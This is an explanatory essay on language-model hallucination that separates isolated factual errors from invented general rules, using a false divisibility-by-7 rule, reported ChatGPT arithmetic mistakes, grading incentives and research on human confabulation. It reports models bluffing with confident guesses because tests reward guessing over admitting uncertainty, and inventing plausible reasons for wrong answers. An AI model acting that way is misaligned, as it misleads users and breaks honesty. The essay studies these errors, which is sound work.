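# Invented explanatory frameworks and isolated factual errors in the output of language models

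## A wrong fact and an invented rule

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They sometimes produce false statements. A wrong birthday is an isolated factual error because it implies nothing about anyone else's birthday. But a model can also produce an invented principle, which is a made-up general rule presented as established. Such a rule implies wrong answers about cases nobody had asked about. The rule and the reasons and examples the model gives for it form an explanatory framework. Researchers usually call both kinds of error "hallucinations".

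### How fluent text can be false

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A long answer takes hundreds of these steps. None of them involves looking up a claim unless the developer has connected the model to a search engine or some other tool.

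The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. Pretraining gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its predictions fit a huge body of text. In post-training, the model answers questions and performs tasks, people or automatic graders score the results, and further adjustment makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces falsehoods to both stages.

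Kalai and colleagues focus their account of pretraining on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so a model can learn it only from its training text, where it may appear once or never. They show that a model that fits this text well will still get some of these facts wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, one should expect false answers on at least a fifth of birthdays.

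The proof relies on an easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can be used as a crude classifier for this task by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. Where nothing distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the classifier misjudges many, so the model must make errors too. The argument would not apply to a program that answered "I don't know" to everything, but such a program would be useless at predicting text. In their view, writing one word at a time does not explain the errors, since human speakers do that as well.

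Post-training removes some of these errors, but others persist because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in a written exam.

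The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), contrasts one-off details, where errors are unavoidable, with recurring regularities such as grammar, where they are avoidable. This contrast largely explains why the output can be both fluent and false. The training data contains the patterns of good English millions of times and a particular birthday perhaps once, so a false sentence about that birthday is as well formed as a true one.

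### What "hallucination" covers

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements generated by language models. In a typical case, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

Others draw the boundary wider. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, also counts text that departs from the material the user supplied, such as a summary that contradicts the article it summarises, and sorts the whole field into eleven categories. A related division separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's own prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Miscounting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" is intrinsic, because the word is there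 in the question. (DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten trials. There is one.)

In psychiatry, "hallucination" means a vivid perception with no outside stimulus. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a philosophical objection to using the word for language models, which is that they are indifferent to truth, a different failing from perceiving wrongly. Researchers also use the word loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the papers on text with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, but four said their own work had done so.

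Kim and colleagues propose classifying errors by whether some rewording of the question produces the right answer. This is useful in practice because an error that rewording can correct is easy to fix. But neither their test nor the split between intrinsic and extrinsic errors depends on how many other answers the same error would make wrong, so either can put a false birthday in the same category as a false law of physics.

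### One question, two wrong answers

Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is divisible by 7. It is, since 7 × 13 = 91. In answer A, the model says that 91 is not divisible by 7, without giving a reason. In answer B, it says that a number is divisible by 7 exactly when its digits sum to a multiple of 7, "as with 3 and 9". The digits of 91 sum to 10, so answer B also implies that 91 is not divisible by 7.

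Answer A contains one error and implies nothing about 84 or 98. Rule B classifies every whole number, and the table compares its classifications with the correct ones for 1 to 100.

| | Divisible by 7 | Not divisible by 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule B accepts | 3 numbers: 7, 70, 77 | 10 numbers: 16, 25, 34, 43, 52, 59, 61, 68, 86, 95 |
| Rule B rejects | 11 numbers: 14, 21, 28, 35, 42, 49, 56, 63, 84, 91, 98 | the other 76 numbers |

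Rule B wrongly accepts ten of the first hundred numbers and wrongly rejects eleven of the fourteen multiples of 7, for a total of 21 errors. It makes 239 errors up to 1,000, and the errors continue without end. The rule is right 79 times in the first hundred, but answering "no" every time would be right 86 times. Nearly all of B's correct answers are rejections of numbers that almost any rule would reject.

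The two answers also differ in how easily they can be corrected. Learning that 91 is 7 × 13 leaves a reader of answer A with no errors, but it leaves a reader of answer B with 20 of the 21 wrong verdicts unless they also conclude that the rule is bad. They might instead decide that 91 is an exception.

### Why the rule convinces

Rule B resembles a true rule. A number is divisible by 9 exactly when its digits sum to a multiple of 9, and by 3 exactly when they sum to a multiple of 3. The teaching site Annenberg Learner shows why with the number 3,455. Each thousand is 999 + 1, each hundred is 99 + 1 and each ten is 9 + 1. The 999s, 99s and 9s are all divisible by 9, so the answer depends only on what is left, which is 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 17. Since 17 is not a multiple of 9 or of 3, neither is 3,455.

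The trick depends on 10 being one more than 9, so it doesn't work for 7, which is three less than 10. A two-digit number with tens digit *a* and units digit *b* is 10*a* + *b*, which equals 7*a* + (3*a* + *b*). The number is therefore divisible by 7 exactly when 3*a* + *b* is, but rule B checks *a* + *b*. For 91, the correct sum is 27 + 1 = 28, a multiple of 7.

Some real tests for divisibility by 7 use the digits, so a reader who vaguely remembers that such a test exists has no reason to suspect rule B. Harvey Mudd College's *Divisibility by Seven* gives two and calls them far less well known than the tests for 2, 3, 5 and 9. One, which extends the sum just given, multiplies the digits from right to left by 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, repeating as needed, and adds the results. For 1603 this gives 3 + 0 + 12 + 6 = 21, so 1603 is divisible by 7. Its plain digit sum is 10, so rule B would reject it.

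The only positive multiples of 7 below 100 that pass rule B are 7, 70 and 77. If *a* + *b* and 3*a* + *b* are both multiples of 7, so is their difference, 2*a*. That means *a* must be 0 or 7, and so must *b*. These three numbers are also among the first that someone looking for a quick example is likely to think of, so a model could offer all three as correct examples even though the rule is false.

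People are often bad at looking for cases that would disprove a rule. In the classic demonstration, from 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a hidden rule and let them work it out by proposing other triples. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Six people got it right at their first announcement. They had tried 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for each one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which summarises this experiment and repeats it with language models, reports the same tendency in eleven models, the newest from 2025. Telling the models to consider opposites or alternatives raised their average success rate from 42% to 56%.

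The parallel with rule B is only partial. Trying cases that fit a guess can refute it when the guess accepts too much, and rule B does. Anyone who tries 16, whose digits sum to 7, sees at once that the rule is false, as does anyone who remembers that 14 is twice 7. A reader who checks only numbers like 70 and 77 would miss the error, but how many readers would stop there is a guess. Readers can check few rules in medicine or law against anything as familiar as a times table.

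### Real errors of both kinds

In *Classification of integers based on residue classes via modern deep learning algorithms*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked several language models for divisibility rules. The open models LLaMA-7B and Falcon-40B failed to produce a correct rule for 7, while ChatGPT succeeded. The researchers graded ChatGPT's rule for 19 as mathematically wrong but, separately, as clear and coherent. Leading models of 2026 are far beyond getting a divisibility test wrong, but the example is still useful because anyone can count the errors.

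Two older conversations show the pattern in more detail. Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here's Why* reports that ChatGPT, when asked to explain its solution to a puzzle about prime numbers, replied that no three-digit prime can begin with 1, 4 or 6, because such a number would be divisible by 3. But the puzzle's published solution uses the prime 149, and the rule would exclude 54 of the 143 three-digit primes.

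The other case dates from December 2022, when Vipul, in *To err is neural*, questioned ChatGPT about elementary arithmetic. Asked whether the product of two primes is always prime, it correctly said no, but added that the product of three or more primes is always prime because a composite number cannot be the product of three or more primes. Both claims are false, since 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, which is composite. Asked next about greatest common divisors, ChatGPT made the same claim about "three or more" primes and reworded the reason to match. Vipul suspected an analogy with its earlier, correct statement that the product of three negative numbers is negative. That is a guess from the wording, though a natural one. If it is right, the false rule has the same kind of origin as rule B.

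Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the announcement of an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A lower overall rate doesn't show which errors remain. Someone who marked only the verdict on 91 would record one error for answer A and one for answer B. Distinguishing them first requires deciding how much a false statement must imply about other cases before it counts as a framework. The two errors may also have different origins. The account of one-off facts fits a wrong birthday well, but it is less clear why a model would make up a false divisibility rule, since the true rules are regularities that textbooks repeat.

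Readers might believe B more readily than A because it gives a reason, or less readily because they can test that reason. A single division is enough to show that A is wrong. Testing B's rule on one well-chosen number also works, but a number picked at random from the first hundred reveals the error only about one time in five. B's wording doesn't show how the model produced it. Tools that read a model's internal activity might show that the model formed the rule from the true one for 9, or that it reached the answer "no" first and added the rule afterwards.

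## What makes an error an explanatory framework

An error is an explanatory framework when the false claim at its centre meets three conditions. The claim is general, so it covers cases that the answer never mentioned. The model offers it as the reason why something is so. The model has also invented it, meaning that no adequate source supports it. A wrong birthday can be invented too, but it is not general and does not explain anything.

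Suppose someone asks why July is hot in Madrid, and a model replies that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. In fact, the Earth is nearest the Sun in early January, and the tilt of its axis causes the seasons. The model offers its claim as a reason, and the claim is general, so it also implies that July is hot in Sydney, where it is the middle of winter. It is less clear whether the model invented the claim, since many people already believe it.

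### Generality

A claim about all members of a group is general in the relevant sense only if observed cases give a reason to expect the same of untested ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with the coins in his pocket. If every coin there on a certain day was silver, it doesn't follow that a copper penny would have been silver if he had put it in with them. The generalization only summarizes a finished list. But if one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is a reason to expect other pieces to conduct, including pieces nobody has tested. Goodman called generalizations like "Copper conducts electricity" "lawlike", whether true or false.

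An invented principle can be lawlike even though it is not a law. In *A Modest Proposal*, Maudlin separates what laws of nature are from what people infer once they accept one, and only the inferences matter here. A reader who accepts a false law will apply it to untested cases as readily as a reader who accepts a true one. By contrast, a reader who accepts a model's false statement that all three of a writer's novels are set in Lisbon gains at most three false beliefs.

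Goodman also argued that grammar can't show which generalizations are lawlike. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds examined after that date to be blue. He thought this was because people generalize using terms that have long been used in prediction, as "green" has. If he was right, a false principle stated in familiar terms, such as digit sums or inflammation, will seem as applicable to new cases as a true one.

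### Slips and bugs

The same contrast is well studied in children's arithmetic. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published a study of wrong procedures that pupils apply consistently, which they called "bugs". Ayres (1995) gives the example of a pupil who answers 796 to 705 − 9 because they turn the 0 into a 9 when borrowing but forget to take 1 from the 7. The same procedure gives 497 for 402 − 5, and both answers are 100 too high. Brown and Burton treated errors that belonged to no systematic procedure as careless slips. Ayres notes that slips have proved less useful to teachers because they are more random.

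Bugs can look like carelessness until somebody works out the procedure behind them. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his answers were random. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, the boy wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. One word problem asked for the total length of a journey, with 2,975 miles travelled and 1,828 still to go. He knew to add the two distances, but answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher, who saw only the answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. The boy also made the same mistake in multiplication.

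Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, credit a pupil with a bug only if it accounts for the pupil's answers to an entire test, predicting both which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. They propose that many bugs originate when a pupil who has forgotten or never learned part of a procedure gets stuck, for instance when trying to take 1 from 0, and improvises a repair to carry on.

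Some wrong answers can't be traced to either a slip or a stable bug. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* reports that computer programs built to diagnose subtraction errors could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed. It is similarly risky to assume that one rule produced several related mistakes by a model.

A bug has generality, but it lacks an explanatory role because the child follows it without giving a reason. A model, by contrast, states its invented principle in words, and may or may not follow it in later answers. A reader who believes the principle ends up with something like a bug.

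### Explanatory role

A claim can be general and explain nothing. The philosopher Philip Kitcher points out in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (1989) that someone who wants to know why a piece of copper expanded when heated gains very little from hearing that all copper does. They would learn more from hearing that heat makes atoms vibrate more strongly and push each other further apart, which also explains why iron rails expand when heated.

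Kitcher's own theory is that science explains by deriving many conclusions from few patterns of argument (an earlier version appeared in *Explanatory Unification*, 1981). A pattern works like a form with blanks. One of his examples is "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", where homozygous means having two copies of the same gene variant. The pattern's instructions require A to be a gene variant and P to be a trait. The statement is true if A is the sickling variant and P is sickle-cell anaemia. A set of patterns has more unifying power if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and has more stringent patterns, meaning that an argument must meet stricter conditions to fit them. "It depends on many factors" would fit any case, so a model that answers like that has not supplied a framework.

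Kitcher requires people to use their patterns of argument consistently, so accepting an explanation of one case commits them to explanations of others. Someone who accepts an argument as the explanation of Mars's path, and admits that the same pattern yields the path of Venus, must accept that it explains Venus's path too. Kitcher also distinguishes explanations that are acceptable, given what a community believes, from explanations that are correct. A community could hold a false principle that unifies the rest of its beliefs very well. How neatly a principle ties cases together is therefore poor evidence that a model got it right.

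Many philosophers reject the unification theory as a full account of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives an objection based on the solar system. Physicists can use the same laws to derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones. Both derivations unify equally well, but people ordinarily count only the first as an explanation. Bangu's *Scientific explanation and understanding* (2016) reports a consensus that causal theories have won, and tries to revive unification against it.

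The definition of a framework needs only the point about consistency, which someone who holds a causal theory can also accept. Anyone who thinks cold broke one bolt in a certain way should expect it to break similar bolts. Kitcher's version has the advantage of also covering mathematics, where nothing causes anything but a model can still give a false rule as the reason a number is or isn't divisible by 7.

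### Invention

An adequate source is a text whose author puts forward the same principle, as established and with the same scope, even if the author is wrong. A joke or a line in a novel would not qualify. The source does not need good evidence, because the condition is meant to separate what a model makes up from what it passes on. If good evidence were required, the answer about Madrid would be an invention even if the model had copied it word for word from a website, since nobody has good evidence for it.

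Outsiders can rarely search the training text of a commercial model, so it is hard for them to check whether the model invented a principle. They have to search published material instead. Failing to find the principle there is evidence that the model invented it, but not proof.

### Hard cases

The table applies the conditions to six errors, several of which sit awkwardly between the two kinds.

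| Error | General? | Offered as a reason why? | Invented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fabricated court case, with no account of what the court decided | No | No | Yes |
| An invented legal doctrine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The popular misconception about summer | Yes | Yes | No |
| A true finding stated too broadly | Yes | Sometimes | In part |
| Twenty false birthdays | No | No | Yes |
| A false mechanism for a single event | Depends on which part is false | Yes | Yes |

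A made-up legal citation can be an isolated error or part of an explanatory framework, depending mostly on the ruling the model attaches to it. In common-law countries a court's decision can bind later courts, so an invented ruling can imply a rule for other cases. If a model invents a case in which a court ruled that a tenant became part-owner of a flat by repainting it, the reader learns a false rule about every repainted flat. Citing the same fictitious case for a rule that courts do apply would be an isolated error, because the rule would be true and only the citation would be worthless. The error could still be serious for a lawyer who files it.

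The misconception about summer misleads a reader about Sydney no matter where the model got it, and it meets every condition of the definition except invention. Excluding it makes sense for studying how models make things up, but much less sense for measuring the harm their errors do. One practical difference is that a suspicious reader can find a rebuttal of a well-known misconception within a minute, whereas nobody has yet written one for a principle the model has just invented.

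When a model states a finding too broadly, the source still supports part of the claim. If a trial showed that a drug lowers blood pressure in adults under 50, and a model writes that it does so in all adults, the model has overstated the finding, because the trial supports the claim only for those under 50. If the model adds that the drug works by relaxing all the body's blood vessels and should therefore relieve migraine, it has invented most of the claim. Many possible answers fall between these two, and there is no obvious point at which overstating becomes inventing.

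If a model gives false birthdays for twenty people, those errors imply nothing about anyone else's birthday. The same is true of false statements that are consistent with each other. A fabricated biography in which the schools, jobs and dates all fit together may be very convincing, but it describes only one person. Errors with a visible pattern are an exception. If a model listed the melting points of twenty metals and put each one 10 degrees too high, a reader who noticed that several were too high might work out a correction for the others. Such errors would resemble a bug, but without a stated reason they would not be a framework.

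A proposed mechanism for one event can be wrong about the event or about the general principle it relies on. Suppose a model outputs the claim that a footbridge fell on a frosty night because cold had made its steel bolts brittle. Some steels do turn brittle in the cold, so if the bolts were sound, the claim is wrong about this bridge but relies on a true principle. Suppose instead the claim is that the bolts failed because frost draws the carbon out of steel. That principle is false, and by Kitcher's consistency requirement, anyone who accepts it should worry about every steel bridge in winter. Both claims are about one event, but only the one about carbon contains a framework.

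The number of wrong words doesn't determine whether an error is an explanatory framework either. Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026), in *ReFACT*, built a set of 1,001 false scientific answers by taking good answers from a Reddit forum and either negating a statement or swapping a term. They call the results confabulations, and one of their examples of a confabulation is the claim that mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration. Only one word is wrong, since respiration uses up glucose and mitochondria produce ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. But the claim is general, covering the cells of nearly every animal and plant. On its own it explains nothing. If a model gave it as the reason muscles tire, it would be the centre of a framework.

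All three conditions are therefore matters of degree. To test for generality, one can look for a case that the answer did not mention but that a reader could judge from the claim alone, once they recognised that the claim covers it. The claim about summer passes because a reader can apply it to Sydney, but a wrong birthday fails. To test for explanatory role, one can delete the claim and check whether the answer still contains a reason. To test for invention, one can compare the claim's scope with that of the nearest source. Reasonable people will disagree about some results, particularly for overbroad findings, but they should agree about most birthdays and most made-up doctrines.

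### The argument that frameworks are worse

The case for worrying more about frameworks than about wrong facts has three premises:

1. A false principle gives people false beliefs about new cases.
2. People believe a false principle more readily than a bare false fact.
3. A false principle is harder to detect and correct.

Therefore a false principle does more harm than a wrong fact that the model states with equal confidence.

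Whether a false principle leads to errors in new cases depends partly on logic and partly on psychology. A false generalization must be wrong about something, but it may be wrong only about cases nobody meets. Engineers build bridges using Newton's laws, for example, even though the laws are false for objects moving near the speed of light. A false principle produces false beliefs only if it is wrong about a new case and the reader remembers it, recognises that it covers the case and applies it.

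The premise about belief draws on the appeal of explanations. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and simple, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Chacón Sartori thinks training on human preferences pushes language models towards the lovely kind. There is some evidence that people like generality in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggesting that people prefer explanations based on relationships that hold across changing circumstances.

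A fact together with a reason for it can never be more probable than the fact alone, because there is more that could be false. A careful reader who knew nothing else would therefore trust the longer claim as a whole no more than the shorter one. It could still be sensible to believe the fact more firmly after hearing a reason if people who can give reasons are usually right, which is often a reasonable assumption about human experts. Experiments on persuasion are needed to test whether readers extend the same trust to models whose reasons don't deserve it.

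A false principle may leave no visible flaw in the answer. Chacón Sartori had language models tune two kinds of software and explain their choices. In the first task, the models tuned a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, and they could observe little of what determined the results. Their success at improving performance exceeded their success at naming the correct mechanism by 31 percentage points. In the second task, they chose settings for training a machine-learning system and could observe more. The gap reversed, with correct explanations exceeding successful choices by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have used coherence to judge which ones to trust. The 61-point difference between the tasks is imprecise (95% confidence interval 33 to 91), and two technical tasks may not be typical.

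Correcting a false principle is harder than replacing a false fact with the true one. The person who withdraws the principle also has to find the conclusions they drew from it, possibly months earlier, and may have no true principle to put in its place.

The premises do not contribute equally, as a simple calculation shows. Let *q* be the chance that a reader believes a bare false fact, and *p* the chance that they believe a false principle together with its verdict on the case at hand. Suppose a reader who accepts the principle applies it to *n* further cases before anyone corrects it, and that it is wrong about a share *e* of them. On average, the bare fact produces *q* false beliefs per reader, and the principle produces *p*(1 + *ne*).

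In a made-up example, *q* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.4, so readers believe the principle less often than the fact, and *e* = 0.2, which is close to the error rate of the false divisibility rule. If readers apply the principle to ten further cases, it produces 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 false beliefs, twice as many as the fact. If they apply it to only two, it produces 0.56, slightly fewer than the fact. A principle can therefore do more damage than a fact even if readers believe it less often. If nobody applies the principle (*n* = 0), the comparison depends only on which error readers believe more often. A principle that is harder to correct has a higher *n*, because it survives longer and gets more use.

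An error that creates more false beliefs does not necessarily do more harm. One wrong drug dose can kill a patient, while a false theory about the origin of surnames may mislead thousands of people without harming anyone. The conclusion is defensible only for errors on similar subjects with similar stakes.

### Two objections in principle

The formula treats a false fact as only one false belief. The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave a reason to doubt this in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He argued for holism, the view that statements are tested against experience together and that each has consequences only in combination with others. A false date of birth, combined with things the reader already knows, implies a wrong age, a wrong star sign and perhaps a wrong belief about whether the person was old enough to vote in a certain election. If every false fact supports further inferences,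 then no error is isolated.

This is right, and it is why the definition of an isolated error allows for "little or nothing" in the way of implications. But the difference in degree is usually large. To get from a birthday to a voting age, the reader has to supply a general rule, and the conclusions still concern one person. A false principle is itself a general rule, so the reader only has to recognise new cases. The difference shrinks or reverses for particular facts that are used constantly, and for these the argument that frameworks are worse fails. A false entry in a medical record saying that a patient has no penicillin allergy could affect every prescription for years, while an invented principle about medieval Icelandic land law may never be applied to a second case.

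Karl Popper's philosophy of science supports the opposite objection, that false principles should be easier to catch. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper pointed out that a single counterexample refutes a universal statement, though no number of favourable cases can prove it. The more a statement rules out, the more chances there are to refute it. A false birthday can be checked against only a few documents, but anyone who knows that December is a summer month in Australia can refute the claim about summer.

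A counterexample is useful only to someone who knows the right answer in at least one case where the principle goes wrong, and people tend to ask models about subjects they don't know well. Peter Wason's experiment with number triples also suggests that many people would not look for a counterexample. Models often hedge too, so a reader who has learned that summer "generally" comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun can treat Australia as an exception.

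Quine's holism makes it less foolish than it sounds to keep a principle after meeting a counterexample. If statements are tested against experience together, a person can always give up something else instead, such as the reliability of the report. Popper knew that theories could be protected in this way and proposed, as a rule of scientific method, that scientists should refuse to rescue a theory with excuses made up for the purpose. His objection is therefore strongest when the principle is exact and about familiar things, and the reader follows that rule. It is weak when the principle is vague and about an unfamiliar subject, because the reader may never be able to test it.

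## Confabulation in people, and what carries over to models

Doctors have long known of patients who defend a false claim with a made-up story and sincerely believe both. Doctors call this confabulation, and researchers now often use the word for language models too. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes a patient called Henry, who has a poor memory because of damage to the front of his brain. Henry says correctly that he is married and has four children. Asked how long he has been married, he answers "4 months", but he has been married for about 30 years. Asked how he could have four children after four months, he says that he adopted them, although they are his biological children.

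Henry's first answer is a primary confabulation. His second, which defends the first against a challenge, is a secondary confabulation. On its own, the wrong length of his marriage would be an isolated factual error. After one sceptical question, he also has a false account of how his family came about, and it fits everything he can remember. That account is not an explanatory framework, because it implies nothing about anyone else's children, but it clearly shows a person inventing a reason for a wrong fact after stating it.

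Henry confabulated only when someone asked him a question. In 1972 the psychiatrist N. Berlyne separated "momentary" confabulations like his, which are plausible and answer a question, from "fantastic" ones, which are often bizarre and need no prompting. In 1987 Michael Kopelman called the two kinds provoked and spontaneous. He studied people with Alzheimer's disease and people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. When these patients retold a story they had just heard, their errors resembled those of healthy people who had heard it much longer ago. Kopelman suggested that provoked confabulation is a normal response to a weak memory, and that spontaneous confabulation also requires damage to the frontal lobes.

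Some people confabulate without any memory loss. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. In most people the left half controls speech, and after this operation it no longer receives information from the left side of the visual field. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that controlled speech had information about the shovel his left hand had chosen, but not about the snow. He was right that shovels are used to clean sheds but wrong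 about why he had pointed to one.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Healthy people can make the same kind of mistake. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the social psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a pretend consumer survey in which they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. When asked directly whether position had affected them, nearly everyone denied it. The researchers had found the effect by accident while trying, without success, to test the influence of smell.

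They concluded that people explain their own choices by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make them, using theories they already held, rather than by remembering how they chose. If so, an outsider with the same theories should give the same explanations. Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long job application and rate the applicant. The researchers varied five factors, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women then estimated how much each factor had influenced their ratings. Other people, who saw no application, guessed how such factors would influence them.

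The two sets of answers were very similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99 (1 would be a perfect match). For ratings of intelligence, the women's explanations were accurate, correlating at 0.94 with the real effects, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate, at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the women's explanations bore almost no relation to the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate explanation of one's own choice isn't evidence of introspection if a stranger could have given it.

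The stockings study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that shoppers usually examined the stockings from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before and switched unless the new pair was worse, they would always end up choosing the rightmost of the identical pairs, and they would be correct to say that they had chosen by quality. Newell and Shanks compare attributing the choice to position with claiming that someone who views one flat a day and takes the one seen on Thursday was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that a habit of shopping around might produce the effect, and conceded that some people might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly.

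In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's paper, a philosopher raises a different problem. Nothing about the stockings favoured one pair, so people had no good reason for their choice, and any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. Testing whether people know their own reasons in that situation is like testing colour vision in the dark. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that the process is what people can hope to observe in themselves.

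Recent measurements suggest that people know a fair amount about how they make choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people choose between options with several features and then say how much each feature had counted. Across the studies, these reports correlated at between 0.57 and 0.86 with the weights that best fitted each person's choices. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing completely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance. However, some of this accuracy could come from people inferring their reasons from good theories about themselves, which is difficult to rule out, according to *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*. The safest conclusion is that people sometimes know why they chose something, but may give a reason just as readily when they don't.

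### Defending a choice that one did not make

The best evidence for that readiness comes from an experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They asked 120 people to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. On three trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to secretly swap the photographs, handed the participant the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

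Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raises the figure to at most 26%. Whether the two faces looked alike made no overall difference. People with unlimited time noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds, but even when the faces were dissimilar, they noticed no more than 27% at the time. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

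Three raters who did not know which trials involved a swap then scored the explanations. They found those for swapped photographs as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some explanations for swapped photographs could not have been true, since someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they had chosen her for her dark hair. Others revealed the original choice, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman praised her smile. Many were too vague to classify because they mentioned only things everyone has, such as a nose or a personality.

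*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research. The method avoids both main objections to the stockings study. The participants did have preferences, so they may have had something to report, and dark hair cannot have been even an indirect cause of choosing a blonde. The effect also extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas after shoppers had tasted or smelled them. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and they missed at least half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

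The experimenters supplied the false premise in these studies, so a participant's only mistake may have been to trust the photograph they were handed. Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading. If people explain swapped and real choices in the same way, perhaps they make up their reasons for the real ones too. But similar wording is weak evidence of a similar origin, and the findings on feature weights count against such a broad claim.

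### False, or merely ill-grounded?

Doctors have usually defined confabulation as a false memory or story that the speaker believes. The philosopher William Hirstein proposed instead that a confabulation is ill-grounded, meaning it is not based on the relevant evidence, and that the speaker does not realise this. Bortolotti agrees, because someone with no access to the evidence can still be right by luck, so a confabulation can be true.

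A confabulated claim can turn out to be true. *Confabulation, Explanation, and the Pursuit of Resonant Meaning* (Stammers, 2018) discusses Martha, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the researchers Linda Örulv and Lars-Christer Hydén observed in a Swedish care home. Martha took the common room for her own living room and the other residents for her guests. She tried to serve them coffee but could not work the unfamiliar pot, and then announced that everyone had already had some. This was true, because the nurses had served coffee earlier. But Martha said it just after failing to work the pot, and Örulv and Hydén inferred from her behaviour over several months that she was protecting her role as hostess. A definition of confabulation that requires the claim to be false would exclude this case.

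The philosopher Sven Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, rejects both definitions, at least for memory. He argues that some genuine memories are ill-grounded and some confabulations are well justified. In his view, a memory is confabulated when what the person seems to remember does not causally depend in the right way on what they once experienced. This definition is stricter, but hard to apply to someone whose past nobody recorded.

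The definition by grounds has a practical advantage for language models because it includes made-up answers that happen to be correct, which a count of false answers would miss. A model that makes up a divisibility rule has done the same thing whether or not the rule is correct. Bernecker's proposal also fits models surprisingly well. It implies that one cannot tell for sure from the wording alone that an answer was confabulated, and would have to know how the model produced it.

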